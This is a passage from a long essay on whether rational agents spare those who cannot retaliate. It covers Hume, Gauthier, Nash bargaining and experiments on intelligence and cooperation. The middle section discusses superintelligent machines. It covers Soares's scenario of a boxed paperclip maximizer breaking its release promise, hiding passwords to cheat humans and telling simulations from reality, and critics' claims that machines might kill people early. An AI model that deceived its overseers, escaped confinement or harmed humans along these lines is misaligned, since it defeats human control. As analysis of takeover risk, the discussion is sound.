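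Forethought therefore thinks governments with the power to tax are the most promising way to pay for such goods, provided that many people share power and can vote on how to spend the taxes. The evidential reasoners described earlier might not need a government, because each would take her own contribution as evidence that others like her were contributing too.

The size of these gains depends on assumptions about what people want. In the examples, people never tire of simulations, and they buy much more of the shared good when it becomes cheaper. Many real people seem to give away a fixed share of their income however much good it does, so coordination would not change how much they gave. If people tire of spending on themselves, one very rich person might buy more of the shared good than many poorer people who can't coordinate, because she would run out of things she wanted for herself.

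Coordination also isn't always good for everyone else. People might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, when it would have been better if they had spent the money on themselves. As with competence in the earlier model, whether better coordination helps or harms depends on what people want to do. A group may also gain more by cooperating among themselves than by including everyone. Suppose a nationalist values spending on her own nation 100 times as much as spending on something that all ten billion people want. If a billion compatriots feel the same way, each dollar she gives up in a deal with them is worth ten times as much to her as a dollar in a deal with the whole world. She would cooperate with her compatriots, and the other nine billion people might get nothing.

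## Whether restraint extends to those who cannot retaliate

The nationalist who makes a deal with her compatriots leaves out people in other countries because she gains more without them. Those people could still trade with her or fight her later, but a newborn baby, a hen and a man in a coma can do neither. Humane conduct includes mercy to such beings, and the positions described so far differ on whether rational agents will show it. If Singer is right, people who reason well will come to care about every creature that can suffer, whatever it can do for them. If restraint is rational only because it benefits the person who shows it, these beings are safe only when someone gains by sparing them.

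### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume, in *Of Justice*, asked what we would owe to a species of rational creatures living among us but too weak in body and mind to resist us or retaliate, however badly we provoked them. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They would have to give us whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would limit our demands.

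This follows from Hume's view that we have rules of justice only because they are useful. Nobody divides up the air, because there is plenty for everyone, and after a shipwreck people may grab whatever keeps them afloat, whoever owns it. Hume says rules of property between us and the weak creatures would be useless too, because our power over them never causes any inconvenience. He must mean inconvenience to us, since the creatures would find such rules extremely useful.

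Hume thought that animals are plainly too weak to retaliate against us. He added that Europeans had imagined the same of the native peoples of the Americas, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in dealing with them. By the Europeans' own reckoning, compassion was the only check on them, and its failure counts against relying on it to protect the weak. Hume also says that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery. Men are strong enough to keep this up only when they act together, he says, and women can usually charm enough of them to break the alliance. So a group's weakness may depend on whether some members of the stronger group side with it.

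Hume also describes how justice spreads. Families join into societies, and societies start to trade with one another, and each time the rules of justice extend further as people learn how useful they are. This resembles Singer's widening circle, except that Hume's stops growing where the rules stop being useful. It therefore leaves out hens, which will never have anything to trade that we can't already take from them.

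### Whom Gauthier's bargain leaves out

Unlike Hume, Gauthier could not appeal to compassion, because he wanted an argument that would persuade people who care nothing for each other. His constrained maximizers therefore keep to terms that self-interested bargainers would accept, and such bargainers have no reason to make concessions to anyone who has nothing to offer them. Critics object that this leaves out animals and people with severe disabilities, and Gauthier largely accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit does not cover them.

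In a paper on contractarianism, the family of theories that base morality on agreement, Eggers explains that Gauthier's theory leaves out coma patients because the other parties would gain nothing by including them. Their inability to agree is not the reason, since Gauthier's agreement is hypothetical and nobody has actually signed it.

A selfish agent accepts Gauthier's rule against making oneself better off by making others worse off because people will refuse to cooperate with anyone who breaks it. The agent has no reason to fear such a refusal from a hen, so the rule does not protect the weak even from robbery. Yet a machine that felt nothing but controlled a dam would get good terms, because the people downstream would need its cooperation.

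*Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen 2016) argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics, and sometimes Gauthier himself, have suggested, and that it can require decent treatment of many animals. One obvious way to get this result is through the preferences of people who have bargaining power. If enough of them love dogs, they will insist on rules against hurting dogs, though this protects only the animals that such people like.

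A community can also make its members look after someone who can never repay them. Suppose each working adult in a village gains 3 points a week from the others' help and gives up 1 point to help care for Edith, who can do nothing in return. The villagers shun anyone who stops contributing. A man who stops saves 1 point this week but loses a net 2 points in every later week. He does better to keep contributing if there is always more than a one-in-three chance that the arrangement will last another week, even if he doesn't care about Edith.

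However, the village could abandon Edith and keep all its other arrangements. This would be just as stable, and each working adult would get 3 points a week instead of 2. The threat of shunning could also make everyone pay to polish a statue, so Edith's protection doesn't depend on her being able to suffer. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the complaint that theories like Gauthier's can't protect the vulnerable from the complaint that they don't guarantee protection. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has answered the first by describing conditions in which self-interested people would protect the vulnerable. The second remains, because whether Edith gets any help depends on which custom her village happens to have.

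### Dividing ten units

Most weak people have something to offer, but not much. Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which identified a compromise between the ecologists and the welfarists, also shows how weak people fare in a bargain.

Suppose two sides can produce 10 units together and must agree on how to divide them. Without an agreement, the strong side would get d units and the weak side would get nothing. If the strong side takes x units, it gains x − d from the agreement and the weak side gains 10 − x. As before, Nash's solution maximizes the product of these gains:

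(x − d)(10 − x).

The two gains always add up to 10 − d, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So x − d = 10 − x, which gives

x = (10 + d)/2.

| What the strong side could get alone | Strong side's share | Weak side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The less the strong side needs the weak side, the smaller the weak side's share. The division is always fair in the sense that both sides gain equally compared with having no agreement. But when the strong side could get 9 units alone, it would lose about a twentieth of its income if talks broke down, while the weak side would lose everything.

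Need doesn't help the weak side either. Suppose neither side gets anything if the talks fail, but the weak side is poor, so its first few units matter much more to it than later ones. If it values y units at √y, while the strong side values each unit equally, Nash's solution gives the weak side only a third of the total, because it has more to lose if the talks fail and so settles for less.

The source of the strong side's 6 units also matters. If it could grow them on its own land, Gauthier would let it start bargaining from 6. If it could get them only by robbing the weak side, he would ignore them and start from zero, and the two sides would get 5 each. A strong side that cares only about its own share would question this starting point. Tomasik thinks any actual compromise will give more weight to those with more power, even if we give every creature equal weight in our own values.

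Tomasik adds that each side's expected future power is what counts. A small movement that expects to grow shouldn't settle early for a small share, just as the founders of a promising company may refuse to sell it. The strong may therefore have reason to be generous to people who might not stay weak, such as the children of a defeated enemy, but they may equally have reason to kill those children.

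### Reasons for the strong to hold back

So far we have assumed the strong side knows that nobody stronger will ever hold it to account, but in practice it may not know this. A man having lunch with a prospective employer has a reason to be polite to the waiter, who can do nothing for him, because the employer may be judging him by it. Someone made invisible by the ring of Gyges might wonder whether another person has a ring that lets them see him.

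The strong might also gain from a general norm of sparing the weak, since they could be the weak ones next time. Suppose any two agents who meet have 1 unit each, and the stronger can take everything the weaker has. Neither knows in advance which is stronger. Each keeps 1 unit under the norm, but without it has an even chance of ending up with 2 units or none.

An agent that values every unit equally is indifferent to the norm, because it gets 1 unit on average either way, though it would favour the norm if fighting destroyed some of the spoils. An agent that values resources at the square root of their quantity gains more from the norm. Two units are worth about 1.41 to it, so an even chance of getting them is worth only about 0.71, compared with 1 for keeping the unit it has. But even this agent would prefer to have no norm if it thought it had more than about a 71 per cent chance of being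 the stronger.

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) extends this reasoning to superintelligent machines. One wakes up near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. The universe is already so old that the machine is almost certainly not the first of its kind, and any older one could crush it. It plans to build terrible weapons and bargain for its survival. To find out what terms it could get, it simulates the oldest machine in the universe, and finds that this "Older Brother" is frightened too, because it also woke up thinking that there was probably an older one.

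Since neither machine can be sure of being the stronger, they agree that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. Some pairs might merge their goals, while in others the stronger machine might leave the weaker one alone in its own star system. They reach this agreement without exchanging messages, as in the cases of superrationality described earlier.

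The Older Brother also asks the younger machine to leave alone every planet where intelligent life exists or might evolve, because it can't protect its values if somebody kills the living creatures who would have built it. It commits itself to destroying any machine that would not have spared those creatures, and the younger machine agrees. At the end of the story, a man on Earth in 2114 asks why humans never met any aliens. He gets only a cryptic hint, but the reader can work out that this agreement is the reason.

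Several readers of the story found weaknesses in its argument. One pointed out that a machine which valued every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. Another thought the second agreement would fail because beings who were never created can't retaliate. Machines that already exist could make peace with each other and wipe out any civilization that might build a competitor, much as established companies might fix prices and keep new firms out. Carrying out the Older Brother's threat would also be dangerous, because a machine that had been conquering civilizations for a million years might be much stronger than the one trying to punish it.

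The Older Brother's answer relies on a case of Parfit's. A man is stuck in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, but if he reasons that way, the driver will expect him not to pay and will leave him in the desert. Similarly, the Older Brother says it will act as if its choices could determine whether it came to exist. The reader who raised the objection would say that the Older Brother already exists, so it has nothing left to secure. They disagree for much the same reason as people who take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

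Even if the agreement held, it would not be very humane. The machines promise to leave living creatures alone, which rules out helping them. For billions of years they would let animals starve and children die of diseases they could easily cure. As another reader noticed, they would have no objection if humans destroyed themselves. They would also have no reason to spare a planet of hens that could never produce anything more intelligent.

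The story's first agreement depends on what weapons the younger machine could build. Another reader discussed three possibilities, which we can quantify using Nash's solution. Suppose the stronger machine owns 9 star systems and the weaker one owns 1.

- If the weaker machine could ruin 99 per cent of everything, neither would have much to fall back on, and they would get about 5 systems each.
- If it could ruin only its own system, the stronger machine could count on 9, and the weaker would get half a system.
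- If it could ruin nothing, the stronger machine could simply take all 10.

Retaliation can therefore get good terms even for a much weaker party, as long as attacking is easier than defending.

### Soares on trading with a stronger mind

In 2022 Soares replied to people who thought that a machine interested only in paperclips might leave humanity a few stars because sophisticated decision theories recommend cooperation. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating in some one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but only because the agent gets more of what it wants that way. The agent would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock would do the same thing either way, and Soares thinks humans would be in the rock's position.

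Soares imagines a machine that wants to make paperclips and is locked in a box. Its human jailer offers to let it out if it will give humanity half of the universe. She can't tell whether it would keep its promise, but she puts the chance at 50 per cent and decides that an expected quarter of the universe is better than nothing. She would have released a treacherous machine that looked the same to her, so the machine loses nothing by breaking its promise and gets twice as many paperclips. It would have a reason to keep its promise only if she could read its mind well enough to release it if and only if it would do so. Soares says that if people understood minds that well, they could probably build one that was good to them without a bargain.

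The machine would benefit from seeming honest, but more from fooling a human. Soares suggests that it could hide a password in its workings and cooperate only with beings clever enough to find the password. It could then trade honestly with advanced aliens while cheating humans.

He also considers whether the machine might behave well in case someone was watching. It might suspect, for example, that it was in a simulation whose creators would reward it for sparing humans. He replies that a very intelligent machine could tell when it had reached the real world, partly because no simulation could offer as much computing power. More importantly, he sees no reason why the creators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, building enormous gold obelisks. The same objection applies to the lunch example, since an employer who wanted someone to collect debts might be more impressed by a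 man who bullied the waiter.

Soares can therefore accept that the universe contains many machines stronger than this one. They make it treat humans well only if they care how it treats humans, can find out, and will act on what they learn. Alexander's machines care because each of them once depended on weak creatures like us. Soares thinks that some aliens might care out of compassion, and might even trade with the machine for stored copies of human minds. People would then survive because the aliens were kind, even though the machine still cared only about paperclips.

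### When mercy is cheap

One of the main replies to Soares is that mercy would require far less than half the universe. People who hope for mercy mostly hope the machine will leave humans a tiny share of what it controls, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, which would still be enough for everyone now alive. Tomasik makes a similar point about the resources needed to keep present-day humans alive.

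To see how much the price matters, suppose the machine thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping what it owns if it is ruthless. Let m be its chance if it spares the weak, and c the share of its resources that this would cost. If it values every unit equally, it does better to spare them when

(1 − c)m > 0.9.

| Share it gives up | Chance it would need of keeping the rest |
|---|---|
| Half | More than 100%, so impossible |
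| 5% | 94.7% |
| One millionth | 90.00009% |

A machine would be justified in giving away half of what it has only if it were in serious danger from someone who insisted on mercy. But even a tiny chance that somebody stronger would object to its keeping everything could justify giving away a millionth. If each extra unit of resources mattered less to the machine than the last, an even smaller chance would be enough.

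Soares agrees that a star would be easier to get than half the universe, but he still expects people to get nothing. A single star is roughly one part in 10²⁴ of everything the machine could reach, and one in 10²⁴ is about the chance that 80 tosses of a fair coin all land heads. He thinks a superintelligence could become confident that the chance its jailer's choice ever depended on its own was even lower. Even if he is right about the jailer, the machine would have to be nearly as certain that mercy couldn't benefit it in any other way. But a very small chance of reward isn't enough reason to spare people, because the machine could do other things with the star that might also be rewarded. It would have to think that sparing people was more likely to please someone powerful than building an obelisk.

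Some people have suggested that if humans elsewhere in a large universe succeed in building machines that share their values, those humans could reward ruthless machines for sparing humans in other places. Soares answers that they would not know which machines to reward, since one might want paperclips and another obelisks, and that they could usually do more good by using their resources at home. He allows that they might trade for an asteroid here and there.

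Others hope the correct decision theory is more generous than the one Soares has in mind. It might require agents to choose as they would have before they knew who they were. An agent that didn't know whether it was the machine or one of the humans would have an excellent reason to favour mercy. But the machine does know, and it would have to be willing to set that knowledge aside, which functional decision theory doesn't require.

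Simple kindness is also more likely to be enough when sparing the weak takes few resources. An agent that cared about the weak even a millionth as much as it cared about everything else might well spare them if doing so took a trillionth of its resources. It could do this even if nobody would ever find out and no stronger agent existed. Soares doubts that machines would have even this much kindness, for the reasons described earlier, but his argument about decision theory doesn't rule it out.

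Sparing humans may, however, require machines to give up more than a small share of resources. One critic thinks machines might well set aside a tiny share for humans, but could still kill hundreds of millions of people while fighting them for control or racing against other machines. Delay puts an agent with rivals at a disadvantage, and anyone it leaves alive might create another rival. In Alexander's story, humans are worth sparing because they may one day build something powerful. A machine that expected no reward for waiting could treat the same possibility as a reason to kill them early.

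## Whether more rational people behave better

The machines in these arguments always work out what would serve them best. People differ in how well they do this, so researchers can check whether those who reason better also treat others better. Most researchers have used intelligence tests, which are quick and reliable. Others have measured how inclined people are to stop and think, and only a few have measured rationality itself. Intelligence and rationality overlap but aren't the same, so most of the evidence on whether more rational people behave better is indirect.

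### Intelligence in repeated games

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American entrance exam. But a university's average is weak evidence about the particular students who took part. Universities with high scores also differ in other ways, such as how rich their students are and how likely the players are to know each other.

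Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had students at George Mason University play ten rounds with one anonymous partner and later take a 45-minute intelligence test based on completing visual patterns. In each round, players got $1 each if both cooperated and 25 cents each if both defected, while a lone defector got $1.50 and the other player got nothing. On average, they cooperated in 40 per cent of rounds. Pairs with higher average test scores cooperated more and earned a little more. Higher-scoring players were also more likely to keep cooperation going in the second round.

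Intelligence seems to predict cooperation more reliably for pairs than for individuals. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a study of twins who played 100 rounds against each other, in which the pair's average intelligence correlated .31 with how often both cooperated. In a 150-round game between other pairs, the correlation was only .1 and could have been due to chance. Several researchers compared individuals' intelligence scores with how often they cooperated and found no clear relationship. This may be because a clever player whose partner keeps defecting will soon defect as well.

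If more rational people behave better, the effect should be easiest to see when clever people play each other. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, arranged such games at the University of Warwick. Students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play in a group of people with similar scores. Hardly any guessed how the researchers had sorted them. In each round, two players got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, and when a game ended, each player started a new one with someone else. In all, 792 students took part, including those who played other games or were sorted in other ways.

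At first the two groups cooperated about equally often. By the end of the 45-minute session, the high-scoring group was cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low-scoring group about 40 per cent.

Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to what players did just after both had cooperated. A player who defects at that point gains 2 points immediately but, if the partner then stops cooperating, earns 23 fewer points in every later round. Lower-scoring players gave in to this temptation more often, and each lapse gave the partner a reason to defect too. The researchers compare these lapses to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people can state a rule when asked but fail to apply it.

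They checked this explanation with a game called the stag hunt, in which neither player can gain by letting down a partner who cooperates. Both groups quickly learned to cooperate and kept doing so. Intelligence therefore made a difference when players had to resist a small gain now to get larger ones later.

The high scorers don't seem to have been nicer than the low scorers. Afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good. High scorers also punished defection at least as readily. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session of high scorers.

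A shorter future might discourage a clever player from cooperating. Suppose her partner either cooperates until someone defects or always defects. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, opening with cooperation gains her 67 points on average against the first kind of partner and loses her 13 against the second, so it is worthwhile if more than about 16 per cent of partners are the first kind. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, she gains only 21 points and could still lose 13, so the threshold rises to about 38 per cent.

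Proto and colleagues also sorted some students by personality instead of intelligence. Agreeableness, the standard personality trait closest to niceness, increased cooperation at first, but the effect wore off. When the researchers mixed students of all abilities, cooperation rose over time among both higher and lower scorers. By the end the two groups were earning similar amounts, so the cleverer students apparently weren't exploiting the others. Low scorers earned about 3.5 points a round less when they played only each other than when they played in a mixed group.

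However, none of these students knew how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players their partners' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In another game, where the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, more intelligent players tried to force their own. So intelligence can hinder cooperation when people know they differ in it.

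None of these studies shows whether intelligence itself causes the difference, since clever students may also be more patient or more used to such puzzles. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers addressed this problem by reducing some players' mental capacity. These players had to remember a seven-digit number while playing, while others had to remember only two digits. The researchers found some evidence that the less burdened players cooperated more in the early rounds and then switched to defection faster in the last five, as a selfish person with foresight would in a game with a known end. This suggests that the same ability can support cooperation early in a game and undermine it near the end.

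### Intelligence in games played once

We should expect intelligence to matter much less in a prisoner's dilemma played only once than in repeated games. Players need very little of it to see that defecting earns more, and it doesn't settle whether they should be kind.

In a 2009 study of trainee truck drivers by the economist Stephen Burks and his colleagues, two drivers each started with $5. The first could send all or nothing to the second, and the researchers doubled whatever he sent. The second could then send back up to $5, which they also doubled. Drivers who scored higher on an intelligence test were more likely to send the money. This could have been selfish, since the first driver profits if the second returns more than $2.50. But more intelligent drivers in the second position also returned more than other drivers did when they had been sent money, and less when they hadn't. They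 had nothing to gain by returning anything, so they were either fairer than the others or following a habit from ordinary life, where people meet again.

Later studies with similar games had weaker results. In one study of people aged 9 to 25, intelligence correlated .14 with trusting a partner and .17 with repaying trust, but neither correlation was statistically significant. In another, at the University of Minnesota, more intelligent students repaid slightly less, though this could also have been due to chance.

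In *Angels and Demons*, Bejarano, Green and Rassenti (2016) created a situation closer to a moral problem at work. They hired students as proofreaders and highlighted 375 places in a set of essays, but only 125 of those places contained errors. Each correct edit earned the customer 5 cents and each wrong edit cost the customer 15 cents, but the proofreaders' pay did not depend on the quality of their work. Some proofreaders got 20 cents for every edit, so they could make more money by changing things that were already right.

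Bejarano and colleagues already had more than 30 measurements of each student, including three tests of intelligence or reflection. One was an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem to measure whether people check their first answer. Some scores correlated with how the students behaved, but the researchers found no systematic pattern and thought the differences were hard to interpret. It was also hard to separate skill from conscience, because a well-meaning student who can't spell might harm a customer by accident. They mention a 2015 experiment in which people who did well on the reflection test showed mild altruism more consistently.

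A much larger dataset suggests that thoughtful people cooperate mainly when it might benefit them. *The role of character strengths in economic decision-making* (Jordan and Rand, 2018) pooled 28 online studies with 13,386 participants, who rated how naturally they expressed each of 24 strengths, from kindness to curiosity, and played various games for real money. The researchers grouped the strengths into four broad traits, including caring and inquisitiveness. More inquisitive people relied more on deliberate reasoning.

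| Behaviour | Relationship with caring | Relationship with inquisitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Helping when it always costs the helper money | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Helping when it may pay if others help too | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Paying to punish someone who has acted fairly | 0.00 | −0.12 |

Zero means no relationship, so even the largest of these effects is small. Inquisitive people were no more generous than others when generosity brought no reward, but they were slightly more cooperative when cooperation might be rewarded. They were also less likely to waste money on hurting someone who had done nothing wrong. This is perhaps the best sign in these data that thinking makes people behave better, though it shows only that they avoid pointless harm. The measures are rough because people rated their own characters, with one question for each strength.

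### Does stopping to think make people selfish?

Jordan and Rand also found that caring people relied more on intuition. This would make sense if people's first impulse is to help and they talk themselves out of it when they have time. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published ten studies supporting this idea. Most of them used a game in which four strangers each decided how much money to put into a common pool. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally, so each player lost half of what she put in, but everyone did better if everyone contributed. People who decided quickly put in more, and people who had to decide within ten seconds put in more than people who had to wait at least that long.

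Rand and his colleagues suggested that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where cooperating is usually in their interest because others will remember it. With time to think, they notice that nobody in the experiment can reward or punish them. On this view, reflection makes people better at pursuing their own interests and therefore less generous to strangers they won't meet again. It needn't make them less generous in repeated games, where cooperation can benefit them.

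In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the ten studies, with more than 3,000 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure than after a delay, in percentage points of the money they had.

| People included in the analysis | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |

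The original researchers had left out people who broke the time limit, and the replication found a similar result when it did the same. But about two thirds of the people under time pressure took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5 per cent of those told to wait failed to do so. Leaving them out means comparing the fastest third of one group with nearly all of the other. If generous people decide faster, or if confused people both hesitate and give less, the fast group will look more generous even if hurrying doesn't change what anyone gives. When the laboratories included everyone, the difference disappeared.

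This is good evidence that the original method exaggerated the effect, but most of the people who were supposed to hurry didn't, so there could still be a smaller one. In 2016 Rand combined 67 studies, including experiments that tired people out or gave them something to remember. He found 17.3 per cent more cooperation when the researchers had encouraged intuition, though only in games where cooperating couldn't benefit the player. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and her colleagues analysed 82 experiments and found a much weaker effect overall, but no clear effect without the six experiments that had told participants to rely on emotion rather than reason.

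The results of those six experiments may reflect what people associate with reason more than what reasoning does to them. People told to follow their feelings in a game about sharing may take this as a hint to be generous, and people told to use reason may take it as a hint to keep the money.

### What people mean by "rational"

In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) compared what people associate with the words "rational" and "reasonable". In one study, 239 people listed three characteristics of a rational person and three of a reasonable person. They described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but were more likely to call rational people logical and unemotional, and reasonable people honest, fair and kind.

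People also expected rational and reasonable players to make different choices. Asked about a prisoner's dilemma, 51 per cent of participants expected a rational person to defect, but only 22 per cent expected a reasonable person to. In dictator games, they expected reasonable people to share more than rational ones. In two further experiments, people told to be reasonable said they would give about 5 per cent more than people told to be rational.

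The researchers then asked 1,116 people to recall a time when they had acted either rationally or reasonably, before playing an ordinary dictator game with $10. Those who had recalled being reasonable gave $4.28 on average, and 9.6 per cent of them gave nothing. Those who had recalled being rational gave $3.96 on average, and 14.2 per cent of them gave nothing. These differences are small, since individual gifts typically differed from the average by about $2, but the recall task alone produced them, without any change in people's ability to reason.

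Most people don't seem to regard being rational as a defect. Grossmann and colleagues found that people tended to want a rational person to represent them and a reasonable person to represent the other side. People also distinguished being reasonable from being nice. If one player cooperated and the other defected, they thought it reasonable but not kind for the first player to defect in the next round.

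The researchers found a similar contrast in Pakistan among bankers, street merchants and rural people who live mainly by barter. It was weaker among bankers and people with more education, who expected a reasonable person to behave more like a rational one. In North America, students who described themselves as rational gave less in a dictator game than those who didn't. An online sample showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. People who think of themselves as rational may therefore be less generous because of what they think being rational requires, whether or not they reason well.

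But people don't always use "rational" in such a cold way. Kellogg Insight's *What Does It Mean to Be Rational?* (2025) describes research by Charles Dorison and Tessa Charlesworth, who used an algorithm to find which words appear in similar contexts across 840 billion words of English from the internet. "Rational" appeared in similar contexts to "logical" and "analytical", as they expected, but also to "ethical", "responsible" and "trustworthy".

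These results are compatible. Grossmann's participants had to distinguish "rational" from "reasonable", which probably encouraged them to assign the moral meaning to "reasonable". On its own, "rational" can cover both meanings. Use of the word also reflects a good deal of prejudice. Across 66 social groups, Dorison and Charlesworth found that it was more closely associated with rich people than with poor people, and with men than with women. People who call someone rational may therefore be responding to her status as much as to her judgement or decency.

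Thinking that everyone ought to be rational is different from valuing rationality for oneself. Ståhl and Turner (2021), in *Epistemic values and the Big Five*, surveyed 222 online workers and 345 students about having beliefs that fit the evidence. People who said this was personally important to them were slightly more agreeable than average, with a correlation of .18 in both samples. People who thought it was immoral to hold beliefs against the evidence were less agreeable, with correlations of −.25 and −.16. Earlier research found that people with this moral view also judge irrational people harshly and prefer to avoid them. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't test how well people reasoned, but it may help to explain why someone who has met a few people who moralize rationality might not expect rational people to be nice.

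### Intelligence and crime

People gain or lose at most a few dollars in most laboratory games, but criminal records provide evidence about more serious harm. In 2012 Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström published a study of all 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 who had taken an intelligence test for military service at about 18. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime by 2009.

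Poverty or bad parenting could cause both low scores and crime, so the researchers also compared brothers. Their measure of the relationship was −0.19 across the whole population, −0.18 after they allowed for the family's social position, and −0.10 when they compared full brothers. Factors that brothers share therefore explain nearly half of the relationship. The rest may be an effect of intelligence, or of things that differ between brothers, such as a childhood illness or head injury.

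Another possibility is that clever people commit just as many crimes but are caught less often. In the 1980s Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested this by asking teenagers in New Zealand what offences they had committed. Delinquents known to the police did not score significantly lower on IQ tests than those the police had missed. This is evidence against the idea for teenage delinquency, but the study didn't cover adults who commit fraud.

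Even if intelligence reduces crime, it may not make people care more about their victims. Intelligent people find it easier to get qualifications and well-paid work, so they have less need to steal and more to lose if they go to prison. They may also be better at foreseeing that a fight will end badly. Hobbes would have expected all of this from people who care only about themselves. A Swede who stayed out of prison for these reasons might behave worse where the police were corrupt or where he belonged to the ruling party.

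Criminal records also leave out legal harm. Someone who designs a misleading pension plan may hurt more people than a burglar does without ever committing an offence. Intelligence helps people reach positions where they can do this kind of harm, but it also helps people become surgeons, who can do a lot of good. Whether the typical effect is good depends on what people in such positions want, as in the model that multiplies competence by concern for others, and we can learn very little about that from assault convictions.

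### Intelligence and moral values

Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found that more intelligent people tended to report caring less about morality, according to Dolan (2025) in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. They asked British adults how much they valued care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity, and tested their verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. The result is some evidence against the idea that intelligent people behave better because they care more about morality.

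In the first study, 802 people answered the moral questions, and 463 of them took the reasoning tests about two weeks later. The second study tested a preregistered prediction on 857 new people. In both, people with higher reasoning scores gave less weight to all six values. The relationships were modest and similar for men and women.

More intelligent people gave less weight to care and equality as well as to authority and purity. Many people would expect the lower weight on authority and purity, and some would call it progress, since valuing authority helps rulers get cruel orders obeyed and concern for purity has often led to the mistreatment of outsiders. The lower weight on care and equality is more surprising. Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical thinking weakens people's immediate moral feelings. If they are right, Singer's escalator may not take people where he expected, because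 reasoning about morality may weaken their feelings about strangers' suffering as well as about disrespect for the flag.

However, the study measured people's opinions, not how they treated others. A nurse who agrees "somewhat" that suffering is terrible may do more about it than a man who agrees strongly. Intelligent people may also be more reluctant to agree strongly with any sweeping statement, which would lower their scores on all six values even if they cared just as much. The study also can't show what causes what. People with weaker moral feelings may be more attracted to abstract thinking and get better at it.

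### Do moral philosophers behave better?

An intelligent person may never have thought much about morality, but moral philosophers think about it for a living. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years studying whether moral philosophers behave better than other people. In their largest study, published in 2014, they surveyed professors in five American states, comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They also checked some of the answers against what the professors did.

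The ethicists had stricter opinions on some questions. About 60 per cent said it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the other groups did not differ significantly. Ethicists were also no more likely to vote, according to public records. When the researchers sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, about 60 per cent of each group replied. In other studies, ethicists were no more courteous at conferences than other philosophers.

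In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on almost every question. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists disapproved of more and said they did less.

These results count against the view that moral reasoning generally improves conduct, but the comparison has weaknesses. Professors choose their subjects, and if people who find it hard to be good were more likely to choose ethics, studying it could improve them and still leave them only average. The other professors were also intelligent people who had probably thought about most of these questions, so a few more years of reflection might not have added much. And the studies looked at everyday matters, such as answering emails, where most people already know what they should do.

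Schwitzgebel has suggested another explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as those around them rather than to be good. An ethicist might decide that eating meat is wrong and also learn that nearly all her colleagues eat it. Her reasoning has changed her beliefs but not her aim, so she can conclude that she is no worse than they are and keep eating meat.

Professors choose their own subjects, a problem researchers can avoid by deciding who studies what. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer did this by dividing 1,332 students in large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the other did the same with an article about giving to charity. Students in each group could also watch a short video. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 students.

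Before the classes, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent for the others. Of the students who had studied meat, 43 per cent said that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

An upsetting video, rather than the argument, may have caused the change. The same researchers therefore ran a second study with 730 students. All of them read an argument for vegetarianism, but only half also watched film of factory farms. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases, with no detectable difference between students who had seen the film and those who hadn't. This result is less secure because this time the researchers did not assign the comparison group at random, and they had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught.

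These experiments are better evidence than the surveys of professors that moral argument can change behavior. But the effect was modest and limited to one habit, and students who had never thought about the question may be easier to influence than professors who have. Hume could also accept the result, because most students already dislike the thought of animals suffering.

### Rationality and effective altruism

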